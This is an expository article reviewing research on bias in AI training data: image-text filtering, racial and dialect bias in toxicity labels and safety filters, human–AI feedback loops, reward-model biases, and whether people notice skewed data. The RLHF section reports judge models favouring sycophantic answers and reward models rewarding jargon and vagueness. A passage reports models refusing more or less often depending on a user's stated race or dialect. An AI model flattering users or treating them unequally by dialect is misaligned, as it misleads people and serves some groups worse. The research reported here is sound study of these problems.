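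CommonPool's makers had already removed text and images that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues still found 4,104 from websites in categories such as pornography and violence. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, close to the share it kept overall. The researchers read the captions but chose not to look at the images. They judged 211 captions sexually explicit, and the CLIP filter had kept 11 of those.

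The filter therefore removed 95% of the explicit captions, although nobody had designed it to do so. The 11 that remained would correspond to about 350,000 in a set of 12.8 billion pairs. The team gives a range of 250,000 to 450,000, but with so few examples a standard calculation gives roughly 180,000 to 630,000. The total would be higher if it included captions in other languages, explicit images with harmless captions, and material from other kinds of websites.

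### Images from poorer households

Hong and colleagues did not train any models. The clearest evidence of how filtering affects models comes from a simpler filter that keeps only English captions. In *No Filter*, a Google DeepMind study, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained separate models on English pairs, pairs from around the world, and the same worldwide pairs with the captions translated into English. They tested the models on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from 63 countries that records each household's monthly income.

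The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the items in households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in those with at least $1,998, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With the translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 48.5% with English data alone to 48.8% with untranslated worldwide data and 50.0% with translated data. The test uses English names for the items, which may explain why translation helped.

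A later Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), compared 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. Because the two sets match in language and size, the comparison isolates the effect of selecting by CLIP score. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of models trained on each set.

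| Test | Random pairs | CLIP-selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Western-centred benchmarks | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| Household items, under $200 a month | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| Household items, over $1,998 a month | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| Landmarks around the world | 44.2 | 46.4 |
| Country where a photo was taken | 68.9 | 78.2 |

CLIP selection made the model much worse at telling where a photo was taken, which suggests that the selected images had fewer of the features that distinguish places. It did not widen the gap in errors between rich and poor households. Errors rose more for the richest households, and the small rise for the poorest was no larger than the changes between stages of the same training run. The evidence that English-only data harms recognition of poorer people's belongings is therefore stronger than the evidence that selecting by CLIP score does.

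The results for gender were also unexpected. When asked to label random images "male" or "female", the model trained on random pairs chose "male" 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the model trained on CLIP-selected pairs. The two studies used different image pools, but evidently a filter that removes more pictures of women does not always produce a model that chooses "male" more often.

### Whose images the benchmarks contain

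As with text, filtering raises benchmark scores. In the largest DataComp experiment, a model trained on the unfiltered pool correctly classified 72.3% of the photos in ImageNet, a widely used test, compared with 76.4% for a model trained on the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score. The average over 38 tests rose from 62.1% to 65.0%. Random subsets of the pool brought no such gain, so the improvement came from which pairs the filter kept. However, *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open dataset of images and text, reports that filtering by four quality ratings from a prompted model generally did not help.

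ImageNet's photos come mostly from a few Western countries, and Pouget and colleagues note that COCO, another standard test, has a nearly identical geographic distribution. Their English-only model scored 2.1 points higher on ImageNet than the model trained on translated worldwide data, but 5.6 points lower on landmarks around the world. It labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would conclude that filtering for English improved the model.

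DataComp used ImageNet both to choose training data and to test the resulting models. Its best filter kept pairs that had both a high CLIP score and an image similar to ImageNet's training photos, which raised ImageNet accuracy to 79.2%. Gadre and colleagues removed copies of the test images, but the training data still resembled the test more closely than the web does. The average over all 38 tests also rose, to 66.3%, so the benefit was not limited to ImageNet. The team reported that ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict results on some individual tests, and that its models did worse on geographically diverse images than models fine-tuned on diverse, curated data.

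Developers can avoid part of this trade-off. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated worldwide data for five-sixths of the time, then on English data for the rest. It matched the English-only model's 70.3% on ImageNet and recognised 45.9% of landmarks, compared with the English-only model's 43.8%. Training on worldwide data throughout had reached 49.5% on landmarks. Mixing the two datasets in equal parts from the start kept more of the landmark gain, at 48.3%, but scored slightly lower on ImageNet, at 69.7%.

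## Toxicity labels and preference ratings given by people

Raters' labels determine what a model learns about the text and images left after filtering. If raters consistently misjudge one group's writing, the model will learn to do the same. Checking the labels may not reveal the bias, because a reviewer who shares the raters' view of a text will agree with their labels.

### Tweets in African American English

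*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. Crowd workers had sorted the 24,783 tweets in the first collection into hate speech, offensive, or neither, and the 99,996 tweets in the second into hateful, abusive, spam, or none of these. The paper estimated each tweet's dialect with the same classifier that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

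The team then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on the two dialects, counting any disagreement with the raters as an error.

| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection | Wrongly classed as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection | Wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
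| Second collection | Wrongly classed as none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier flagged nearly half of the dialect tweets that raters had not labelled offensive. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this, because the classifier agreed with the raters on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. The error rates imply that raters had labelled about nine in ten of the dialect tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging almost all of them.

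The bias carried over to a set of 56 million other tweets, where the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. The gap was smaller when the team grouped tweets by the race that users had reported in a survey, at 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found a bias against African American English with all five.

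Commercial software had similar problems. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the second sentence is harmless to speakers of the dialect. The problem also affects other groups with their own ways of talking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

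These correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong. The tweets in the first collection came from a search for 1,000 terms from Hatebase, so its dialect tweets may have contained more slurs than usual. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues provided more direct evidence with an experiment in which three groups of raters judged 1,351 tweets, with five raters from each group per tweet. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the dialect that the software had detected, along with instructions that described dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often raters answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

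| What raters knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the groups read the same tweets, so the differences must come from the raters and their instructions. Mentioning the dialect did not significantly change whether raters themselves took offence, but the other reductions were statistically significant.

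The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Some raters may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the raters were white. But the experiment does show that a label can depend on information missing from the dataset. A reviewer who sees only the tweet and its label lacks that information, as did the raters who saw only the tweet.

### Raters' beliefs

A follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), examined who gives such labels. In it, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs, including some from an established scale of racist attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words.

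People with higher scores on the racism scale rated the prejudiced posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09). Racist attitudes therefore explain about a third of the variation in ratings of the prejudiced posts (the square of the correlation), but less than 1% of the variation in ratings of the posts in African American English.

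In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters judged posts in African American English to be more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The raters' race made no clear difference to their ratings of the dialect in either study, which the team had not expected. Recruiting more Black raters might therefore not be enough to remove the bias, though the second study included only about 35 Black participants.

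The team also compared the ratings with the Perspective API's scores for the 571 posts. For prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the team called the comparison a pilot. Averaging the ratings or taking a majority vote, as most datasets do, hides such disagreements from anyone who later uses the labels.

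### Biased labels or missing examples

A classifier can also become biased against a dialect without any biased labels. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) tested this in an audit of safety filters that check a user's prompt before an image generator draws anything. The team had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into each of five dialects. About half of the prompts were toxic.

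The existing filters erred in different directions. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English, but only 8.0% of those in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation software rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English and 26.9% of those in African American English. Random typing errors that changed prompts about as much as dialect did, according to CLIP, affected the open-source filter much less, so it was probably reacting to features of the dialects and not just to unusual text.

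To find the cause, the team retrained the open-source filter's underlying model on different mixtures of standard English and dialect prompts, keeping the total number of prompts the same. Each rewritten prompt kept the original's label, so the labels could not be biased towards any dialect.

| Standard English in the training data | Average gap in false alarms between a dialect and standard English (points) | Accuracy on the worst-served group |
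|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | 5.2 | 84.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| One-sixth (equal shares) | 0.0 | 99.95% |

The gap almost disappeared once 1% of the training prompts, or about 40, were in a dialect. The figures in the top two rows varied widely across the ten training runs, and some runs had hardly any gap.

This suggests that a lack of examples can be enough to produce a bias. But more examples would not have fixed the tweet collections. The first already contained many tweets in African American English, and adding more labelled by the same raters would probably have reinforced the bias. Developers therefore need to know whether a bias comes from too few examples or from how raters labelled them.

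The test was also easier than moderating real posts. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photos and the toxic ones from a collection of risky prompts, and the retrained filter told them apart almost perfectly. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect versions. Forty examples might help much less with real posts.

### Sad faces

Toxicity has no objective measure, so raters' errors are hard to measure. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a task with correct answers. Fifty people each saw 100 grids of 12 faces, for half a second per grid, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face blended sad and happy expressions, and exactly half of the grids were more sad.

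Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias too small to show up reliably in a sample of 100 answers. But an image classifier trained on all 5,000 answers labeled 65% of new grids sad. When trained on the correct answers instead, the same classifier was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

The researchers suspected that noise in the answers caused the increase, because participants had been right only 63% of the time. They tested this with two artificial sets of labels, each 53% "sad". In the first set, they switched 3% of the labels and left the rest correct, and the classifier trained on it reproduced the bias of 3 percentage points. The second set was random, and the classifier trained on it classified every grid as sad.

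This makes sense if a classifier has to choose one answer. When the labels are random, the faces provide no information about them, so the classifier does best by always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time. A classifier that reported probabilities could instead give "sad" a 53% chance and leave the bias at its original size. Toxicity labels are also noisy, since raters often disagree, so a similar effect may have contributed to the errors on dialect tweets.

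The bias then passed back to people. New participants first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the grids sad. In the next stage, they gave an answer for each grid, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's were "sad" 56% of the time on average and 61% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear change. They changed their answers in 11% of cases where the other person disagreed, compared with 33% when the classifier disagreed.

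People may not notice this influence. In a separate task, participants estimated how many moving dots were going to the right, with help from accurate and biased algorithms. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both influenced them equally.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the new participants' answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. Judging faces in half a second also differs from reading a post. Still, the result gives developers reason to be cautious about showing raters a model's suggested label, because the raters may gradually adopt the model's bias and pass it on to the next dataset.

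### How ratings become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers use raters' choices between two answers to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

A common formula connects the scores, r, to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If one answer scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose that answer 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, so whatever raters tend to prefer, for good or bad reasons, raises the score.

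While training the chatbot, developers usually apply a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty. In theory, the best result is a chatbot that gives each answer with a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose raters choose answers with bullet points over equally good prose 65.5% of the time. The reward model then scores answers with bullet points 0.64 points higher. If the chatbot originally used bullet points in half its answers, the formula gives the following results.

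| β | Answers with bullet points after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 96% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the chatbot uses bullet points as often as raters chose them, but with a weaker penalty it uses them far more often. A moderate preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the chatbot, even if the reward model fits their choices perfectly.

Some choices may not express a preference at all. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), for example, raters who are short of time may rely on superficial features, and raters who are unsure but have to choose may pick an answer arbitrarily. The paper recommends letting raters answer "unsure".

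### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that can make an answer look better than it is: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The team first examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models, and describes the choices in that dataset as human. Raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

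The team then had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the dataset. They also tested three commercial language models that developers use to judge answers.

Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with being preferred by a strong reward model and −0.12 with being preferred by people, so people on the whole slightly disliked what the model rewarded. Reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, where they differed in more than half of the pairs. The commercial models chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose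 it about half the time.

By contrast, both the models and people strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. The models seem to have learned a real human preference here, though it may lead to lists where prose would be better.

The result for jargon suggests that raters may not have liked jargon in itself. When people in the experiment compared answers that differed mainly in jargon, they were less favourable to it than expected from the training data. In ordinary answers, jargon may often accompany real expertise, so raters could choose the more expert answer for good reasons and the reward model could wrongly attribute their choice to the technical words. A reviewer checking those choices would find nothing wrong with them.

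To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted feature. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly affected their scores on a standard test. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where the original models had been no more biased than people.

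### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to regard text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this preference helps explain mode collapse, in which a chatbot gives only a few of the many good answers it could give. In one of their examples, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same pun about getting "mugged" each time.

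They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it, and proposed that raters' scores follow this formula:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the pretrained model)

If α is above zero, raters favour typical text. The team estimated α using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

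In theory, if the answers are equally good, the bias raises the chatbot's original probability of giving each one to the power γ = 1 + α/β, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. For example, a model might originally tell three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total gives new shares of about 78%, 17% and 5%.

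| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 78% |
| Joke B | 30% | 17% |
| Joke C | 20% | 5% |

A slight preference for the more familiar of two equally good jokes is enough for this to happen, even if no rater rejects joke C as bad.

The estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The team calculated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the two are on different scales. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A pretrained model may assign higher probability to clear and fluent answers, which raters could reasonably consider more helpful.

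To get around mode collapse, the team used verbalized sampling, in which a user asks, for example, for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. On an automatic measure of diversity from 0 to 100, this raised the average from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. The chatbots could therefore still give varied answers but seldom did when asked for one at a time.

Asking for several jokes at once accounts for much of the gain in variety. People rated how different the two jokes in each pair were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities had a larger effect for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

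Later research complicates this account. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the target data on some datasets. But it also notes that preference training has been shown to reduce diversity, and that collecting more ratings does not remove the cause. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that later training made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging texts.

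Neither of the 2025 studies asked raters whether they were aware of their preferences. The raters may well have been unaware, since few people would give familiarity as a reason for choosing an answer, but this is an assumption.

### Reactions to a user's dialect

Training on human ratings can also hide a bias without fully removing it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024. The language models they tested expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but made negative judgments when only the dialect of a text suggested the speaker's race. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A developer who tested such a model only with questions that name a race could conclude that the bias was gone.

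Haq and Saldías examined how two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, respond to users who state their identity and to users who only suggest it through dialect. They collected more than 24,000 one-sentence answers to prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others did not, but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

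Stating that the user was Black made the models refuse more often, while writing in a dialect reduced refusals almost to zero. The answers to dialect writers were somewhat closer to the original Wikipedia text than the answers to users of standard English. They were also more negative, especially about politics and religion.

As in the 2024 study, the models treated dialect differently from an open statement of race, but here they were answering users rather than judging them, and dialect speakers got some benefit. The different treatment may be partly due to tone. The instruction in African American English began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" response, while the standard version was neutral. Including a casual request in standard English would have helped separate the effect of tone from that of dialect.

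No one has traced either result to particular training data. One possible source is pretraining text, in which Deas and colleagues found very little African American English. Another is preference data. Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often preferred mainstream English. To test the role of ratings, researchers could train one copy of a model on preferences from raters who knew the dialect of each text and another copy on preferences from raters who did not, then compare how the copies respond to dialect.

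## An experiment on whether people notice skewed training data

The belief that reviewers overlook bias in training data rests mostly on arithmetic and on how developers build datasets, and few researchers have tested it on people. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) ran three online experiments in which 769 laypeople saw the pictures that had supposedly taught an AI system to recognise emotions. Most saw no racial bias, even when the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black.

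### Five sets of faces

The team built 12 versions of a mock system for classifying facial expressions. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the happy faces in the first experiment were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a model trained on them could learn to treat skin colour as a sign of emotion. In the second experiment, participants might see only white faces in both categories, which would give a model no examples of other racial groups. Most participants in these two experiments were white.

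For the third experiment, the team recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of pictures.

| Happy faces | Unhappy faces | Problem for a model |
|---|---|---|
| White | Black | Race predicts emotion |
| Black | White | Race predicts emotion |
| White | White | No Black faces to learn from |
| Black | Black | No white faces to learn from |
| Both races | Both races | None |

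In each experiment, the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most participants reported no bias. In the third, Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

Some versions also showed the system classifying white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly. People who saw these errors tended to base their opinion on them and ignore the training pictures. In Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen recalls AI systems that failed to recognise her face and speech, probably because she is an Asian woman, and says she often realises a system is biased only after something like this happens.

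Professionals often start from a model's errors too, as Qian and colleagues found among model developers at Google. In *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), nine of 11 practitioners saw a use for software that traces a model's bias to causes in its training data. Starting from errors can reveal only biases that show up in the outputs someone checks.

### Totals that look balanced

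A link between two features can be hard to see because each feature may look fine by itself. Suppose a dataset contains 100 faces.

| | Happy | Sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Black | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Half the faces are white and half are happy, as in a dataset with 25 faces in each of the four groups. A reviewer who counts races and emotions separately will find nothing wrong. But 80% of the white faces are happy, compared with 20% of the Black faces, and a model could classify 80% of the pictures correctly from skin colour alone. To find the problem, the reviewer has to count the faces in each combination of race and emotion.

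This can't be the whole explanation for the results, because in the starkest version every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, so seeing the pattern required no counting. Sundar was surprised that people missed it "even when it was staring them in the face", and suggested that people trust AI to be neutral. A clearer display might help people who miss the pattern, but those who see it and trust the AI anyway would need to learn how models use such patterns.

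The question about equal treatment cannot separate participants who missed the pattern from those who noticed it but did not report bias. To report bias, a participant had to notice the pattern, realise that a model would learn it, and regard the result as unequal treatment. Someone could easily see that all the sad faces were Black but assume that the software looks only at mouths and eyebrows. If 70% of participants noticed the pattern, 60% of those realised that a model would learn it, and 80% of those regarded the result as unequal treatment, only about 34% would report bias.

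The experiments are therefore good evidence that laypeople don't infer bias from training pictures, but weaker evidence that they don't notice the pattern. The higher figure for Black participants could mean that they noticed the pattern more often than white participants, or that they noticed it equally often but were more likely to expect it to lead to unfair treatment.

Data reviewers should do better on the second step, because they know that a model will use whatever patterns help it. It is less clear whether they do better on the first step, since even AI researchers have struggled to tell text datasets apart by reading samples.

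### Wrong labels are easier to see

An earlier experiment used a similar mock system but varied the accuracy of the labels. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, told 430 people that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 faces, then showed them a sample. In one version, every label was right. In the other, half of the happy faces were labelled sad and half of the sad faces were labelled happy. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.10 in the first version and 1.77 in the second.

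People who look at a page of labelled faces can therefore judge whether each label fits, and reading a sample catches that kind of error. The two experiments asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that people find faulty items much more easily than faulty proportions. Chen and Sundar also cite their own 2021 poster, which reported that users could not distinguish racially balanced labelled data from imbalanced data.

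After the labels, some participants saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. The next table shows how much they trusted the system's competence, on the same scale, grouped by how credible they had found the training data.

| Results shown | Low credibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| All four faces right | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| White faces right, Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

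Credible data raised trust considerably until people saw the system fail on Black faces. After that, it made almost no difference to trust, but people who found the data credible were still more willing to act on the system's answers. Good labels may therefore encourage people to rely on a system they have just seen misclassify every Black face.

The errors were only moderately persuasive. Participants who saw them rated the system's racial bias at 4.07 on average, close to the midpoint of the scale, compared with 1.70 among those who saw no errors. Their caution was reasonable, because if a system makes two mistakes on these four faces for reasons unrelated to race, both will fall on the Black faces one time in six.

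### Signs of diversity

In another study by Chen and Sundar, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), 597 people used a system that did or did not display racial diversity in its training data and among the people who had labelled it. Those who saw signs of diversity in either place expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more.

That trust is sometimes misplaced. The dataset of 100 faces above is half white and half Black, so a chart of its racial make-up would reassure people, even though a model trained on it would learn to associate Black faces with sadness. However, Chen and Sundar cite research by Anik and Bunt in which showing people the demographics of training data helped them identify biases. A chart of race by emotion would expose the problem in this dataset, but someone would first have to decide to chart those two features together.

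### Engineers with a datasheet

A datasheet describes a dataset by answering a standard set of questions, such as how its makers collected the data and which uses it suits. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems. Her 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and had 3.5 years of experience on average. She asked them to plan a face recognition system that would help a chain of jewellery shops spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour.

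All participants received 171 photos, described as a random sample of the training data. Boyd had selected the photos so that about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed people who appeared male. She also gave 11 participants a datasheet. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes, then answered increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

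| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| When asked about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet seems to have helped, but the groups were small. If it had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in its favour about one time in seven. The counts also include other issues, especially privacy. In Boyd's breakdown by issue, five participants with the datasheet and four without it mentioned bias in the training data while working, which is almost no difference. The breakdown lists 17 mentions of bias but her text gives 15, so these figures may be slightly off.

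Only two of the 23 participants, one in each group, first raised an issue while looking at the photos. Knowing about racial bias in face recognition was evidently not enough to recognise it in the pictures. One engineer without a datasheet brought up such bias within 90 seconds, before opening the photos, then looked at them and called the data "almost uniformly distributed".

The datasheet, by contrast, stated that the source of the photos was heavily white and male, so engineers who read it didn't have to discover the imbalance themselves. A datasheet can't report a bias that the dataset's makers missed, but the plain facts in it may still help a reader find a problem that the makers don't mention. Half of the issues that participants noticed while reading the datasheet came up during technical passages, such as the description of how the makers had selected the photos.

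A direct question worked better than either the photos or the datasheet. By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one ethical issue. The other participant had a datasheet but never opened it. Some of this awareness may reflect the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which were under way during the sessions in July 2020. None of the participants was Black, so the study can't show whether Black engineers would have noticed more, as Black laypeople did in the Penn State experiment.

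Participants who noticed the imbalance disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photos to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted similar accuracy for each group. Two considered darkening photos of white people, but one of them quickly dropped the idea because facial features differ as well as skin color.

### Reminders, guidance and experience

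A larger experiment measured what engineers did with biased data instead of what they said about it. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers, most of them in a machine learning bootcamp, write programs that predict people's mathematical ability from details in a job application. One group received representative training data. The other three received data in which some kinds of people were missing or underrepresented. One of these three got no help, another got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the third got the reminder plus a plain-language guide to correcting such data.

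The data mattered most. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, partly because they also worked harder on them. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, the scatter in the errors, and not bias, the average error in one direction. The two add up as follows:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a program underestimates women's scores by 6 points on average, with a variance of 64. Its average squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and cuts the variance to 36, the average squared error falls to 72, but the program still underestimates their scores by 6 points on average. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would think the reminder had dealt with the bias.

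Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it. As a group, the engineers given the guide wrote worse programs than those given only the reminder.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. This is compatible with the Penn State result, because noticing a bias and correcting it in code are different skills, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. However, two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's program improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men's programs.

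More recent evidence suggests that people who clean data can introduce bias. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, gave 51 people, most of them in technical jobs, small tables based on the Canadian census and asked them to flag incorrect or suspicious records. Two records were unusual but valid: a software engineer in the far north and a female construction manager with a high income. Thirty-one people flagged at least one of the two, and they were more confident than participants overall. If reviewers delete such records, the dataset will look tidier but contain fewer people who defy expectations.

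The task may exaggerate the problem, because an unusual record is a reasonable answer to a request for suspicious ones, and in practice a reviewer might check it before deleting it. In another part of the test, twenty-four participants thought that Li Wei, an HR manager earning $72,000, and Wei Li, a "People Operations Lead" earning $71,000, were the same person. The researchers counted this as a clear mistake, but the two job titles mean nearly the same thing.

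Participants showed bias even though more than half of them had formal training in ethics or fairness. Senior participants showed more bias on most measures, although the subgroups were small.

After seeing which records an expert had flagged, 46 participants changed at least one decision, and 31 of them moved towards the expert's view. Only five switched when a machine suggested that a teacher probably had no education beyond high school, but that suggestion was implausible enough to make most people wary. A second reviewer who sees the first one's flags is therefore a weaker check than one who works alone.

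## Text datasets that a classifier can tell apart and readers cannot

The people in those experiments had to judge whether data was fair or faulty. A simpler test is to show someone a single item and ask which dataset it came from. If two datasets were random samples of the same web pages, neither people nor software could do better than chance. But software does far better than people, so the datasets must differ in ways that readers overlook.

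### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros introduced the test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets used in object recognition research and trained a simple classifier to name the source. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Most people in Torralba's and Efros's labs scored above 75%, but they knew such datasets from their work and saw the images that were easiest for the classifier to place.

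Some datasets were easy to recognise because they had different purposes, such as collecting street scenes or single objects. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset favoured side views, and another had many racing cars.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with much larger collections that were meant to be varied. Their main test used YFCC (photos from Flickr), Conceptual 12M (captioned web images) and DataComp. A neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

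Liu and He also tested 20 machine learning researchers on 100 images each. Participants could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, but their average accuracy was only 45.4%, and just two scored above 50%. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the others. As a check, Liu and He split one dataset at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could memorise its training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones.

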